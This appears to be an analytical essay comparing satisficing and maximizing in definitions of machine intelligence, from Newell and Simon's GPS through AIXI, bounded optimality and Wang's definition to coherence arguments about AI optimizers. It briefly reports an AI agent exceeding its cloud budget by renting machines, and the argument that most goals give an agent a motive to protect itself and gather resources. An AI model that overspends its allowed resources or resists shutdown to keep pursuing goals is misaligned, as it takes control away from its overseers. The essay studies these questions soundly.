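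### Means-ends analysis and the General Problem Solver

Newell and Simon's simplest example of intelligent search comes from school algebra:

$$AX + B = CX + D$$

A solution is any number that makes the two sides equal when it replaces *X*. A crude program could generate numbers and test each one. The solution to 9*X* + 4 = 2*X* + 9 is 5/7, so a program that tried only whole numbers would run for ever, and one that tried decimals of finite length would get closer and closer without ever passing the test.

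A better program uses two kinds of information. The first is that adding the same quantity to both sides of any equation of this type, or dividing both sides by the same non-zero number, leaves the solution unchanged. The second is how the current expression differs from the target form, which has *X* alone on the left and a number on the right. These differences change as the program works.

| Current expression | Difference from the desired form | Operation that removes it |
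|---|---|---|
| 9*X* + 4 = 2*X* + 9 | There is an *X* term on the right | Subtract 2*X* from both sides |
| 7*X* + 4 = 9 | The left side has an added number | Subtract 4 from both sides |
| 7*X* = 5 | *X* has a coefficient of 7 | Divide both sides by 7 |
| *X* = 5/7 | None | Stop |

Every line has the same solution as the line above it, so the program never generates an expression that leads to a wrong answer. The tree has a single branch. Newell and Simon admitted that this makes it an odd example of search, since it involves trials but no errors.

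Means-ends analysis is the method of finding a difference between the present state and the goal, then choosing an action that reduces it. It was the core of the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell, Simon and Shaw first wrote in about 1957. They took many of its methods from transcripts of people thinking aloud while solving problems. GPS kept its problem-solving method separate from the facts of any one task, so for each new task a person had to describe the starting point and the goal, list the available operations, and specify which kinds of difference mattered.

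If that operation couldn't be applied, GPS set a new goal of creating the conditions for it, and pursued that goal in the same way. A driver who wants to cross town but finds the car's battery flat does something similar by looking for a charger. GPS generally followed one approach a long way before going back to try another, and it finished when no differences remained.

The General Problem Solver (GPS) was less general than its name suggested. The person who prepared the task did much of the difficult thinking, and Newell and Simon said in their lecture that how a system could work out its own representation of a problem was still an open research question. Always reducing the difference from the goal can also mislead a problem solver, because some solutions require moving away from the goal first, as when a driver has to reverse out of a dead end. According to the National Academy of Sciences'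 memoir *Allen Newell*, Newell concentrated increasingly on the inflexibility of GPS and the other early programs, and spent his last decade on a successor called Soar.

### Goals as tests and goals as quantities

The account seems to fit satisficing very well. GPS treats a goal as a test that a candidate either passes or fails. In the algebra problem, 5/7 passes, and no other number could be a better solution. GPS stops when it has a solution and doesn't look for a shorter derivation. Simon's chooser of 1955 worked in much the same way. The chess program that Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in the late 1950s could use an explicit acceptance level, playing the first move that reached it.

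Passing a test can also be described as maximizing a quantity, one with only two values, like the pay-off in Simon's 1955 model. In practice, though, a searcher whose plan has passed a test has no reason to look for a better one, whereas a searcher who wants as much profit as possible still has a reason to keep looking after finding a profitable plan. Checking that a candidate passes is also easier than proving that nothing beats it, as in Simon's example of a diet that only had to stay under a maximum cost.

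Limited resources also link satisficing to the lecture's account of intelligence. In 1955 Simon used them to explain why choosers settle for options that are good enough. In the lecture, he and Newell used them to explain why a system needs intelligence at all, since a machine that could examine everything at once would gain nothing by choosing its next step wisely. On this view, stopping at an acceptable answer is a wise choice because it frees effort for the next problem.

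But heuristic search doesn't have to end in satisficing. Newell and Simon noted that chess programs search mostly to evaluate moves, because they usually can't search as far as checkmate. Such a program gives each position it reaches an approximate score, and it can then play the highest-scoring move it has examined. A program that does this searches selectively, as the hypothesis requires, but maximizes over what it has found. The 1975 hypothesis therefore supports Simon's claim about how limited agents search more strongly than his claim about when they stop.

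### Newell's principle of rationality

Newell came closer to a general statement about stopping standards in his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, published in a journal in 1982. Newell (1980) proposed in *The Knowledge Level* that an observer can describe an intelligent system by what it knows, what it wants and what it can do, without describing its program. People already do this with one another. They expect a friend who knows about cars to be able to fix one, although they know nothing about the friend's brain. Newell's law for predicting behaviour from such a description is the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action.

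Newell contrasted the principle of rationality with physics, where such sweeping laws usually pick out an extreme, as when light takes the path of least time. The principle, he wrote, has no built-in notion of "optimal or best". If two actions lead to the same goal, the agent selects both, by which Newell meant that both remain candidates. He called this the "equipotence of acceptable actions".

Suppose a traveller knows that the train, the bus and a taxi would all reach the airport by noon. If arriving by noon is the only goal, the principle selects all three. If the traveller also wants to spend less than £20 and the taxi costs £45, the principle alone is not enough. Newell added a rule that an agent with two goals keeps only the actions that serve both, which leaves the train and the bus. The theory doesn't predict which of them the traveller will take.

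Newell allowed that an agent might also have a general goal such as minimizing cost or effort, which would usually reduce the candidate actions to one. His principle leaves the agent's goals open, so it neither requires maximizing nor rules it out. A traveller who wants to go as cheaply as possible has to take the cheapest option, but one who wants to spend less than £20 can take any option below that price.

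The principle can't determine what an agent will do when its goals conflict or when it doesn't know what its actions will lead to. Newell listed the usual remedies, including preferences between goals, expected value and minimizing the greatest possible loss, but he didn't think any of them would yield a principle that always determines the agent's action. His example was Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess learns that one door in an arena hides a tiger and the other a beautiful rival. Her lover must open one of them, and she signals which. The story ends without revealing her choice, and Newell argued that even someone who knew everything she knew and wanted couldn't predict it.

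Utility theory offers an answer for the princess by assigning a number to each outcome. Newell dismissed this in a footnote. He argued that such systems work only because the theorist assumes the agent already has preferences covering every choice, which abandons the attempt to explain choices by goals and knowledge. Economists could reply with their "as if" defence, but it gives up the kind of explanation Newell wanted.

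Newell traced his view back to Simon's work of the 1940s, which contrasted the administrator who makes real decisions with the "economic man" of theory. But in one respect Newell's agent looks much more like economic man. A satisficer has to search, and stops because searching takes time and effort, whereas Newell's agent, as an observer describes it, doesn't search at all. It knows everything that follows from what it knows, so an agent that knew the rules of chess would also know how to play perfectly.

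Newell knew that people don't fit this description, which he called a "radical approximation". It predicts very well that people can find their own bedrooms, but very badly what they will make of a new set of mathematical axioms in a short time. He assigned search and the resources it uses to a lower level of description, the level of programs and data. His principle therefore shares the satisficer's standard that any action that attains the goal is good enough, but leaves out the limits that Simon thought made satisficing necessary.

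### A scale with a top

Even if a goal is only a test to be met, measuring intelligence by the achievement of goals can reintroduce maximization. Newell and Simon said that intelligence is "not an all-or-none matter", and they measured progress by how well programs did in each field and how many fields they covered. Early chess programs counted as successes if they played legally and with some sign of purpose. Later ones played like human beginners, and within ten or fifteen years some could compete with serious amateurs. Each game is won, drawn or lost, but the ability to win games varies by degree, and more of it counts as more intelligence.

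On such a scale, if one program solves 40 problems out of 100 and another solves 70, it's natural to ask about a system that solves all 100, and then about harder problems. The definition doesn't limit how hard a stated end can be. Later researchers wrote formulas that score a system over a huge range of goals and environments.

Newell explicitly described the top of the scale. He held that systems are rational "precisely to the extent" that they approximate the description in terms of knowledge and goals. A perfectly rational agent would use everything it knew in everything it did, with no limit on calculation, and bounded agents fall short of this. Newell also wrote that describing a system in this way means expecting it to do "whatever is within its power to attain its goals", a phrase that could come from a definition of a strong optimizer.

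Simon's moving standard creates a different problem. When reviewing how well heuristic search had worked, Newell and Simon remarked that "success can be guaranteed by setting aspiration levels low", and failure by setting them high. They were talking about the standards people use to judge programs, but the remark applies equally to a program that sets its own. The chooser in Simon's 1955 account lowers its standard when it can't meet it. Similarly, a house seller who keeps cutting the asking price will eventually get it, but this doesn't show skill at negotiating. Measuring ability by goals achieved requires a fixed goal, whereas a satisficer has to adjust its goal to cope with a difficult environment.

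In the lecture, Newell and Simon equated intelligence with the ability to use information about a problem so that the system reaches a solution "as quickly and directly as possible". They seem to have wanted to minimize search, though they didn't ask for the best solution.

### Which parts of the tension survive

The ranking alone does not conflict with Simon's position. A locksmith who can open 95 locks out of 100 is better than one who can open 60, but both stop once a lock is open. Only someone comparing the locksmiths needs the count. Similarly, a program can score very high on Newell and Simon's measure while treating each goal as a test and stopping when it passes.

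The same reasoning greatly weakens the argument from Newell's perfect agent. A traveller with unlimited powers of calculation would know every way of reaching the airport by noon for less than £20, and Newell's principle would still treat all of them as acceptable. More computing power makes this agent better at reaching its goals without giving it new ones. The preference for least search isn't a problem either, since it concerns the effort of finding an answer and doesn't change the standard for accepting one.

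However, the principle doesn't favor mild ways of reaching a goal over drastic ones, just as the sales target didn't for the company that bought up its competitors. Chartering a helicopter is as acceptable as catching the bus, unless some other goal rules it out. This may not matter for an easy goal, because the agent is likely to think of the bus first. A more demanding goal might leave only drastic actions, and an agent that does whatever is within its power would take one.

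Uncertainty is a more serious difficulty, because even when a goal is pass or fail, the chance of passing can be higher or lower. Suppose the train gives the traveller a 90% chance of arriving by noon and the taxi a 99% chance. A traveller who adopts expected value, as Newell suggested agents might, will choose the taxi, and would prefer anything that offered 99.9% to the taxi. The traveller could instead satisfice over the chance itself, accepting any way of travelling that is at least 90% likely to work. Simon's 1953 draft included a rule of this sort. But treating a goal as a test doesn't determine the 90% threshold, so somebody has to choose it.

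People can set a goal that requires the best solution, such as finding the shortest route through twenty cities and proving that none is shorter. A system that achieves this goal has maximized, and its success counts as intelligence on Newell and Simon's measure. High intelligence in their sense therefore includes the ability to maximize where that is feasible, but a system with this ability won't necessarily use it when its goal requires less.

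An observer can't tell from a system's success alone whether its goal is to find a good enough option or the best one. Simon and Newell observed that the behaviour of a well-adapted system mostly reflects its task, and that its limits show only when the task strains them. On an easy problem with one right answer, a satisficer and a maximizer do the same thing. To tell them apart, an observer needs to see them choose among several acceptable options of different quality, with enough spare capacity to compare them.

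The conflict over moving standards remains unresolved. People who can't solve a problem should sometimes switch to an easier one and sometimes persist, and those who judge this well are surely more intelligent than those who judge it badly. Simon's principle for moving the standard was too vague to show when to give up. He and Newell didn't need a better one in 1975, because they measured intelligence against ends that somebody had already stated.

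## Definitions of machine intelligence with and without limits

Newell and Simon included "some limits of speed and complexity" in their definition of general intelligence but never stated what the limits were. Later researchers have disagreed about whether limits belong in the definition. If intelligence means doing as well as possible, however much time and computation that takes, a satisficer falls short. But satisficing may be part of what makes an agent intelligent if intelligence means coping with too little time and knowledge.

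### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would work for any machine, animal or person. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they condensed ten expert definitions of human intelligence into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." This is close to Newell and Simon's measure, but with more stress on variety and no mention of limits.

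Legg and Hutter expressed their definition of intelligence mathematically by having an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, but what earns the reward differs between environments. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because nobody can explain a task in words to a rat or a simple program, a problem animal trainers already get around with food.

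They also had to decide how much a reward now is worth compared with a reward later. Researchers often shrink future rewards by a fixed percentage per turn. At 5% per turn, however, an agent gains almost nothing by planning more than about 20 turns ahead, and for any such horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter instead admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The agent's expected total in an environment *μ* is *V*, and its universal intelligence is a weighted sum of these totals:

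$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here *π* is the agent and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, subject to the cap on reward. *K(μ)* is the Kolmogorov complexity of environment *μ*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the simplest environments count most.

Legg and Hutter justified these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10. A more complicated formula also fits these four numbers and gives 58 next, but testers mark that answer wrong.

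A toy version with only two environments shows how the sum works. In one, the agent picks "up" or "down" on each turn and earns a reward whenever it changes its choice. In the other, it plays chess. If the shortest descriptions of these environments were 4 and 10 bits long, the alternating game would have a weight of 1/16 and chess a weight of 1/1,024. Real descriptions would be longer, especially for chess.

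| Agent | Reward in the alternating game | Reward in chess | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess specialist | 0 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| Simple learner that can't play chess | 0.9 | 0 | 0.0563 |
| Able agent that settles for 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.0476 |
| Able agent that takes all it can get | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0571 |

The simple learner scores 64 times as much as the chess specialist. Legg and Hutter wanted this kind of result, and argued that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would score below a very basic program that records which actions have led to rewards. Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it.

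The agent that settles for 0.75 could do as well as the last agent in the table, but it scores a sixth less and falls behind the learner that can't play chess. In a particular environment, stopping early may not reduce the reward, because the reward reaches its maximum as soon as the agent has done well enough. But the full sum covers every computable environment, and many give a little more reward for each improvement. An agent that habitually settles will therefore score lower than an otherwise identical agent that doesn't.

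The result of this calculation depends heavily on the weights. If the two environments swapped weights, the chess specialist would score 64 times as much as the simple learner. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter themselves pointed out a related weakness. The length of the shortest description depends on the programming language used, so changing the language can change which of two agents ranks higher. They expected the effect to be minor for very capable agents. They also wondered whether humans would score very well, since much of the brain is specialized for processing information from the human senses.

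### The case for leaving resources out

Legg and Hutter reviewed four definitions of intelligence that mention limited resources, including Newell and Simon's, and called this condition "either superfluous, or wrong." They argued that if limits are an unavoidable part of reality, the condition is superfluous because every agent meets it. If limits are avoidable, the condition is wrong, because it would be odd to say that machines built with some vastly more powerful kind of computing weren't intelligent because they no longer lacked resources.

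Legg and Hutter argued that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources behind it. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human wouldn't count as more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. They thought efficiency mattered a great deal to engineers, who want as much intelligence as possible from each unit of computation, but they treated it as a separate quantity.

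They applied the same principle to the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which converses by looking up its replies in a table too large to build. If such a machine did well across a wide range of environments, they would call it intelligent, however it worked. On their measure, a solver who tried every arrangement of dominoes on Newell and Simon's damaged checkerboard would score the same as one who noticed that the missing corners were the same colour.

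Neither Newell and Simon nor Pei Wang, whose definition was another of the four, proposed measuring intelligence per gram of brain, though the rat is a good argument against doing so. The claim that limits are superfluous is also weaker than it looks, because in Legg and Hutter's mathematics the environment waits for the agent's next action, so thinking takes no time. A real machine's limits lower its score only when the world changes while it is thinking, and their formula leaves that out. The omission may be harmless in a definition of the word "intelligence", but it matters more if the definition is supposed to show what the most intelligent machine anyone could build would be like.

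### AIXI and its time-limited version

The agent with the highest possible universal intelligence is AIXI, which Hutter had defined several years earlier. On each turn, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, giving more weight to simpler ones. It then works through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is therefore a maximizer of expected utility in the textbook sense, with reward as its utility. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI's equations, so its top score is expected.

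No computer can run AIXI. AIXI weights each environment by the length of the shortest program that describes it. One could look for that program by trying all programs in order of length, but some run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. A short program that is still running might yet produce the right description, so it can't be ruled out. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter explains that a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action. But nobody could be sure that it had settled, and it would take far too long to be practical.

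Even if the weights were available, AIXI would have too much to calculate. With two possible actions and two possible responses on each turn, there are over a trillion ways for the next 20 turns to go, and AIXI has to consider them for every environment that is still possible.

Hutter also discusses the travelling-salesman problem, which Simon used in his 1976 essay. A version of the agent that already knew the distances would state the shortest route on its first turn, because the theory allows it to check every route internally. Hutter calls this "solution" unacceptable in terms of performance, and says the theory contributes nothing to solving the problem until it takes computing time into account. In Simon's terms, AIXI specifies substantively rational behaviour but provides no usable procedure for producing it.

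Hutter's answer was AIXI*tl*, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It has a chosen maximum length *l* for programs and a maximum time *t* for each turn. AIXI*tl* searches for programs that provably never overstate their expected reward. On each turn, it runs all those within the limits and takes the action recommended by the program with the highest estimate. By this estimate, it therefore does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof that it never overstates its expected reward.

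In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter estimates the computation time for each turn at around 2ˡ × *t*, where *l* is the maximum program length in bits and *t* is the time allowed for each program. This is in addition to an enormous one-off search for proofs. A 100-bit program is roughly as long as a twelve-letter word. Running every 100-bit program for only a millionth of a second would make a single turn take about 40 million billion years, and useful programs are much longer than 100 bits.

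*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* states that AIXI*tl* is superior to any brute-force chess player that takes time *t* per move, provided AIXI*tl* may take 2ˡ times as long. This comparison strongly favors AIXI*tl*, since a brute-force player with that much extra time would look many moves further ahead. Limits of this kind don't make AIXI*tl* a satisficer, because it still examines everything within the limits and picks the highest estimate.

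### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard that compares agents running on the same hardware. They objected that AI had taken perfect rationality as its ideal, although no real machine could achieve it. Researchers had instead written programs that would eventually make the ideal choice. A chess program of this type picks the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

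Their alternative, bounded optimality, applies to programs where perfect rationality applies to actions. If *M* is a machine and *L*ₘ is the set of all programs it can run, the bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest value:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

*V(l, M, **E**)* is the average utility of what happens when program *l* runs on machine *M* in the environments **E** where the designer expects to use it. The clock is part of the environment, so *V* includes the consequences of thinking for too long, such as losing on time in tournament chess. A personal computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any of about 2 to the power of 67 million programs. At least one of them must have the best expected tournament result on that computer, so the standard can always be met. Russell and Subramanian did not identify that program.

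Russell and Subramanian worked out bounded-optimal programs for a simple machine that sorts mail. It reads the postcode on each letter and has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. It can also put the letter in a reject bin, which takes no time. Suppose the machine has three reading rules that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and are right 20%, 50% and 70% of the time, as in one of their examples. Suppose also that a letter arrives every six seconds, and that a correctly sorted letter is worth 1, a wrongly sorted letter 0 and a rejected letter 0.3, because a person can sort it later. With a fixed deadline, the best program is the single rule with the highest value among those that finish in time.

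| Machine | Time the three rules take | Best reading rule that finishes | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double speed | 1, 2.5 and 3.5 seconds | 70% right | Use the 70% rule |
| Standard | 2, 5 and 7 seconds | 50% right | Use the 50% rule |
| Half speed | 4, 10 and 14 seconds | 20% right | Reject every letter unread |

The ideal agent would send every legible letter to the right bin at once. On the half-speed machine, a program that ran the most accurate rule would still be reading when the next letter arrived. The best program for this machine never reads a letter, so trying to approximate the ideal agent would be the wrong way to start writing it. Russell and Subramanian suspected, without claiming to have proved it, that this problem was general, and that designs that eventually reach the ideal answer might be poor starting points for programs that have to answer in time.

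When letters arrive at irregular intervals, the best program often runs a quick rule first to have an answer ready, then a slower one that may improve on it. In a simulation where reading accuracy rose with reading time and an average of six letters arrived per minute, the best sequence of rules did about 7% better than the best single rule, without extra computing power.

### What bounded optimality keeps of Simon

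Russell and Subramanian accepted Simon's premise that a theory of rational agents has to include the agents' limits, but they dropped his good-enough standard. In their account, Simon's satisficing designs were valuable for describing how people and organizations behave, but were not a general theory of how to design an agent. They asked which program is best, so finding an acceptable one was not enough.

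Aspiration levels reappear in one of their theorems, about an all-purpose program for situations where nobody knows in advance how much delay will reduce the value of an answer. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 unit of time, then the best for 2, then 4, then 8, and so on. In their example, it does at least as well as a program designed for the particular situation if its machine is four times as fast. Where the effect of delay is predictable, they give the program an aspiration level, and it stops when its answer is good enough.

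This program satisfices in Simon's sense, and it meets a relaxed version of their standard, which allows a machine that is faster by some fixed factor. But its aspiration level is the quality that the best program for that situation would reach. Someone has to work out that level first, just as someone had to know the housing market before $15,000 was a sensible price to accept.

Bounded optimality also moves the maximizing from the agent to its designer. Russell and Subramanian describe the utility function as outside the agent, where it defines the designer's problem. The sorter that rejects every letter, for example, doesn't compare options or represent a goal. A machine can be bounded optimal, but the best program may be out of reach for its designer, who has to search an astronomical number of programs with a limited brain and a limited computer. Russell and Subramanian could find the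 best program only for very simple designs, and said that doing so would probably be difficult for larger ones. A designer facing the full problem would presumably have to satisfice.

### Wang's definition

Pei Wang, an AI researcher who built a reasoning system called NARS, treats limits as central to intelligence. He defines it as an information-processing system's capacity to adapt to its environment with "insufficient knowledge and resources", a definition that *A Discussion to Qualify Intelligence* (2014) dates to 1995.

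*Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) sets out precisely what Wang means by "insufficient". The system must be finite, with too little storage for all its information and too little time to process it. It must be open, meaning that its designers haven't specified the content of its tasks in advance. It must also work in real time. Deep Blue was finite and played against the clock, but its designers knew its task in advance, so it does badly on Wang's definition as well as on Legg and Hutter's.

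Legg and Hutter's definition puts AIXI at the top of its scale, but Wang's excludes it because, although AIXI has to learn about its environment, it has unlimited resources for doing so. It can consider every possibility every time, so it never has to decide what to think about or what to forget. For the same reason, Wang's definition would exclude the machine that Newell and Simon left out of their theory, which could explore every branch at once.

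*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) describes AERA, a system for controlling machinery whose developers adopted Wang's assumption. In both AERA and NARS, thinking consists of continually dividing limited resources among many small tasks, whose results affect the next division. AERA's developers called Wang "virtually alone" in championing the assumption. This is a strange claim about a field that Simon helped to found, though perhaps few other researchers had based a working system on the assumption.

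Legg and Hutter's main objection is that Wang's definition would deny intelligence to an almost unbelievably powerful machine, which certainly conflicts with how people use the word. But the objection applies to fewer machines than it seems to, because whether resources are sufficient depends on the task. A computer a million times faster than today's would still be finite, and it would still lack the time to consider everything if it had to handle open-ended tasks under time limits. Only a machine with enough resources for any task would fall outside the definition.

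Wang could also reply that a technical definition may depart from ordinary usage. Chen (2026) explains in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that Wang took his criteria for a good definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap wanted a scientific definition to resemble the everyday concept, but allowed considerable differences if the definition was exact, simple and useful for finding general laws. His example was "fish", which covered whales and dolphins until zoologists found a narrower meaning more useful. A definition of intelligence that excludes AIXI might be useful in the same way.

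Carnap's demand for exactness is harder for Wang to meet. *A Discussion to Qualify Intelligence* finds his definition appropriate but says that problems arise in quantifying intelligence. The three conditions determine whether a system is in the right situation to show intelligence, but they don't establish how to compare two systems that both adapt. "Adapt" is also vague. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* agrees with the researcher François Chollet that an intelligent agent should adapt to unknown tasks, but notes that Chollet and Wang may mean different things by the word.

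Legg and Hutter's formula is exact, but no one can compute its value. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this made the formula hard to turn into a practical test, and they looked for a version that researchers could use. Wang's definition can't give a number even in theory.

### A tolerated failure rate and a budget

Recent work often uses limits to define what an agent is, and leaves intelligence undefined. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, wanted to prove something about any reasonably competent agent, so they needed a definition that didn't require perfection. Their "bounded" agent has two parameters. One is a failure rate *δ*, and the other is the largest number of steps *n* in the goals it can handle. For every goal *ψ* of up to *n* steps, it must satisfy:

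$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \ge (1-\delta)\, \max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi)$$

The right-hand side is the best chance of success that any agent could have, reduced by the failure rate. In the paper's example, a robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. It may choose either course, and it is judged by how its chance of success compares with the best possible.

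Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who knows how such an agent acts on different goals can work out a model of its environment. The model gets more accurate as the goals get longer. Suppose an agent is at least half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps. If an action has a 50% chance of leading to some result, the model will put that chance between 40% and 60%. The proof covers environments that are finite, fully visible to the agent and governed by fixed rules. It doesn't assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, which would require consistency conditions that the researchers say current agents don't satisfy.

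The failure rate works somewhat like an aspiration level, since an agent can meet the definition without being the best. But this standard depends on the optimum, whereas a satisficer's doesn't. Suppose a traveller's train has a 90% chance of arriving by noon and a taxi has a 99% chance. With a failure rate of 10%, the traveller needs at least 0.9 × 99%, or 89.1%, so the train will do. With a failure rate of 5%, only the taxi will. If the best route had only a 1% chance, a route with a 0.95% chance would pass either test. Simon's satisficer, insisting on 90%, would reject every route and either look for another way to travel or lower its standard. To check whether an agent meets the definition, an observer also has to know the best possible chance, which is knowledge Simon thought real choosers lacked.

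Ian Foster, a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago, offers a definition closer to Simon's view. Foster proposes that computer science should treat agents as a basic concept alongside programs and files. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) defines agency as pursuing goals under bounded resources, and cites Simon's bounded rationality and satisficing as its foundation. Foster concludes that engineers may have to judge an agent's decision by the information, time and resources it had at the time, so a reasonable decision that turns out badly could count as correct behaviour.

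However, Foster's limits aren't fixed as Simon's were. In Foster's example, an agent monitoring a company's cloud computing service notices something odd and responds by renting more machines and calling paid tools. The company discovers the cost after the agent has exceeded its budget. Because such an agent can acquire more resources, its limits exist only if somebody enforces them. Foster's open research problems include methods for enforcing limits before the money is spent. Without enforcement, the argument that limited agents must satisfice is weaker, because the agent can pay to keep searching.

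### How much maximizing each definition requires

Suppose two mail sorters have identical hardware. Sorter A stops reading once its answer is 95% likely to be right, then is idle until the next letter arrives. Sorter B uses that time to reach 99%, the highest probability possible.

If each correct letter earns a reward, Legg and Hutter's measure gives B the higher score. A's score in this environment would equal B's only if the reward stopped rising at 95%. If A stops early in every environment, it will rank below B overall, even though it could do everything B does. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that can't do better from one that doesn't try. Universal intelligence increases with reward, and a perfect maximizer has the highest score.

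For Russell and Subramanian, the answer depends on what the post office values. If it values only correct letters, B has the better program. If the electricity for the extra reading costs more than the four additional correct letters in every hundred are worth, A's program is better, even though A satisfices. The best program therefore doesn't have to be a maximizer.

With a failure rate of 5%, both sorters qualify as bounded agents under Richens and colleagues' definition, since A needs only a 94.05% chance of success. Reducing the failure rate to 1% would exclude A. Requiring more competence in this sense leaves less room for settling, and at a failure rate of zero the agent has to maximize its chance of success on every goal. It could still treat each goal as a test, as Newell's traveller did, and have no preference between two ways of passing that are equally likely to work.

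Under Wang's definition, an observer would compare the sorters not by accuracy but by changing the task, perhaps by sending letters in an unfamiliar script or doubling the rate at which they arrive, and seeing which sorter adjusts. Spare time might help A adjust, or more thorough reading might help B. Foster would want to know what resources each sorter was allowed to use.

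## The case that capable AI will be a strong optimizer, and its critics

A definition that ranks maximizers highest doesn't cause anyone to build one. Sorter A stops reading when its answer is 95% likely to be right, and it could keep working that way for as long as the post office used it. People who expect capable AI to be a strong optimizer need to explain why systems like A would change, or why more ambitious systems would replace them. They argue that rivals can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences, that almost any goal gives an agent a motive to protect itself and gather resources, and that developers keep the systems that achieve the most.

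### Sure losses

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) described an agent with circular preferences. It prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, so it would keep driving between the cities, wasting time and fuel. It would do worse if it met a dealer whom it would pay $1 to swap any ticket for one it prefers. Starting with a ticket to Chicago, it would swap for New York, then Memphis, then Chicago again, ending with the same ticket and $3 less.

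| Swap | Ticket the agent now holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Chicago | $0 |
| Chicago for New York | New York | $1 |
| New York for Memphis | Memphis | $2 |
| Memphis for Chicago | Chicago | $3 |

The agent is back where it started and $3 poorer, and it agreed to every swap. Philosophers call this a money pump. An agent with $300 could repeat the cycle a hundred times before it ran out of money. No utility function fits its preferences, because the number for Memphis would have to be higher than the number for New York, New York's higher than Chicago's, and Chicago's higher than Memphis's.

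Inconsistent beliefs can lose someone money in a similar way. Someone who thinks rain is 60% likely, and also thinks a dry day is 60% likely, should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.20 and together always pay $1. Omohundro argued from the expected utility theorem that any agent that does not act as if it maximized expected utility is open to this kind of exploitation.

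He then explained why such agents would become rarer. Rivals in a market have an incentive to find and profit from each other's irrationalities, and competing species do something similar in evolution. But rivals only create pressure to fix the weaknesses they have found. An AI that could examine and rewrite itself would look for every weakness that anyone might exploit and remove them all "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

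This condition matters a lot for an agent with limited computing power. Thirty items in a shop make over a billion possible baskets, and no real shopper has consistent preferences over all of them. A bounded agent should fix an inconsistency only when the likely loss outweighs the computation needed to find and fix it, so it will leave most of them alone. It can also limit the damage with little computation by refusing to pay for a ticket it has held before. The agent in the table would then stop at Memphis. It would have lost $2 and would hold a ticket it likes less than the one it started with, but the dealer couldn't get any more money from it.

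### What coherence permits

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, argued that an agent that removes all its inconsistencies need not pursue a goal in the world with great determination. He accepted that an agent that departs from expected utility theory is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and does better in at least one situation. But he argued that the theory rules out much less than people think.

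A machine that prints the letter A once a second and does nothing else perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the history in which it does exactly this and 0 to every other history. It also can't be exploited through a series of losing trades, because it never trades. Dovetail noted that one can construct such a function for any sequence of choices, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that coherence alone doesn't rule out any behavior.

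Few people dispute the logic of Shah's argument. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls it "technically sound" but holds that he missed a connection between coherence and goal-directedness. The best-known attempt to supply one is Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). Grace defined goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argued that behaviour the coherence arguments permit "may still be discouraged by them".

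The ticket buyer shows how that could work. It could become consistent by developing a taste for going round in circles, in which case its $3 bought something it wanted. But a buyer that noticed its money disappearing, and minded, would more likely settle on a ranking of the three cities, keep to it and reach a destination. On this reading, pressure towards coherence makes an agent better at pursuing things it already wants. It has no effect on the machine that prints A, which loses nothing by carrying on. So the argument from sure losses needs a separate premise, that the agent starts out caring about things in the world such as money or destinations. That premise isn't far-fetched, since most people who build AI agents want them to care about such things, or at least to act as if they did. But it depends on the designers' aims and doesn't follow from the theorem.

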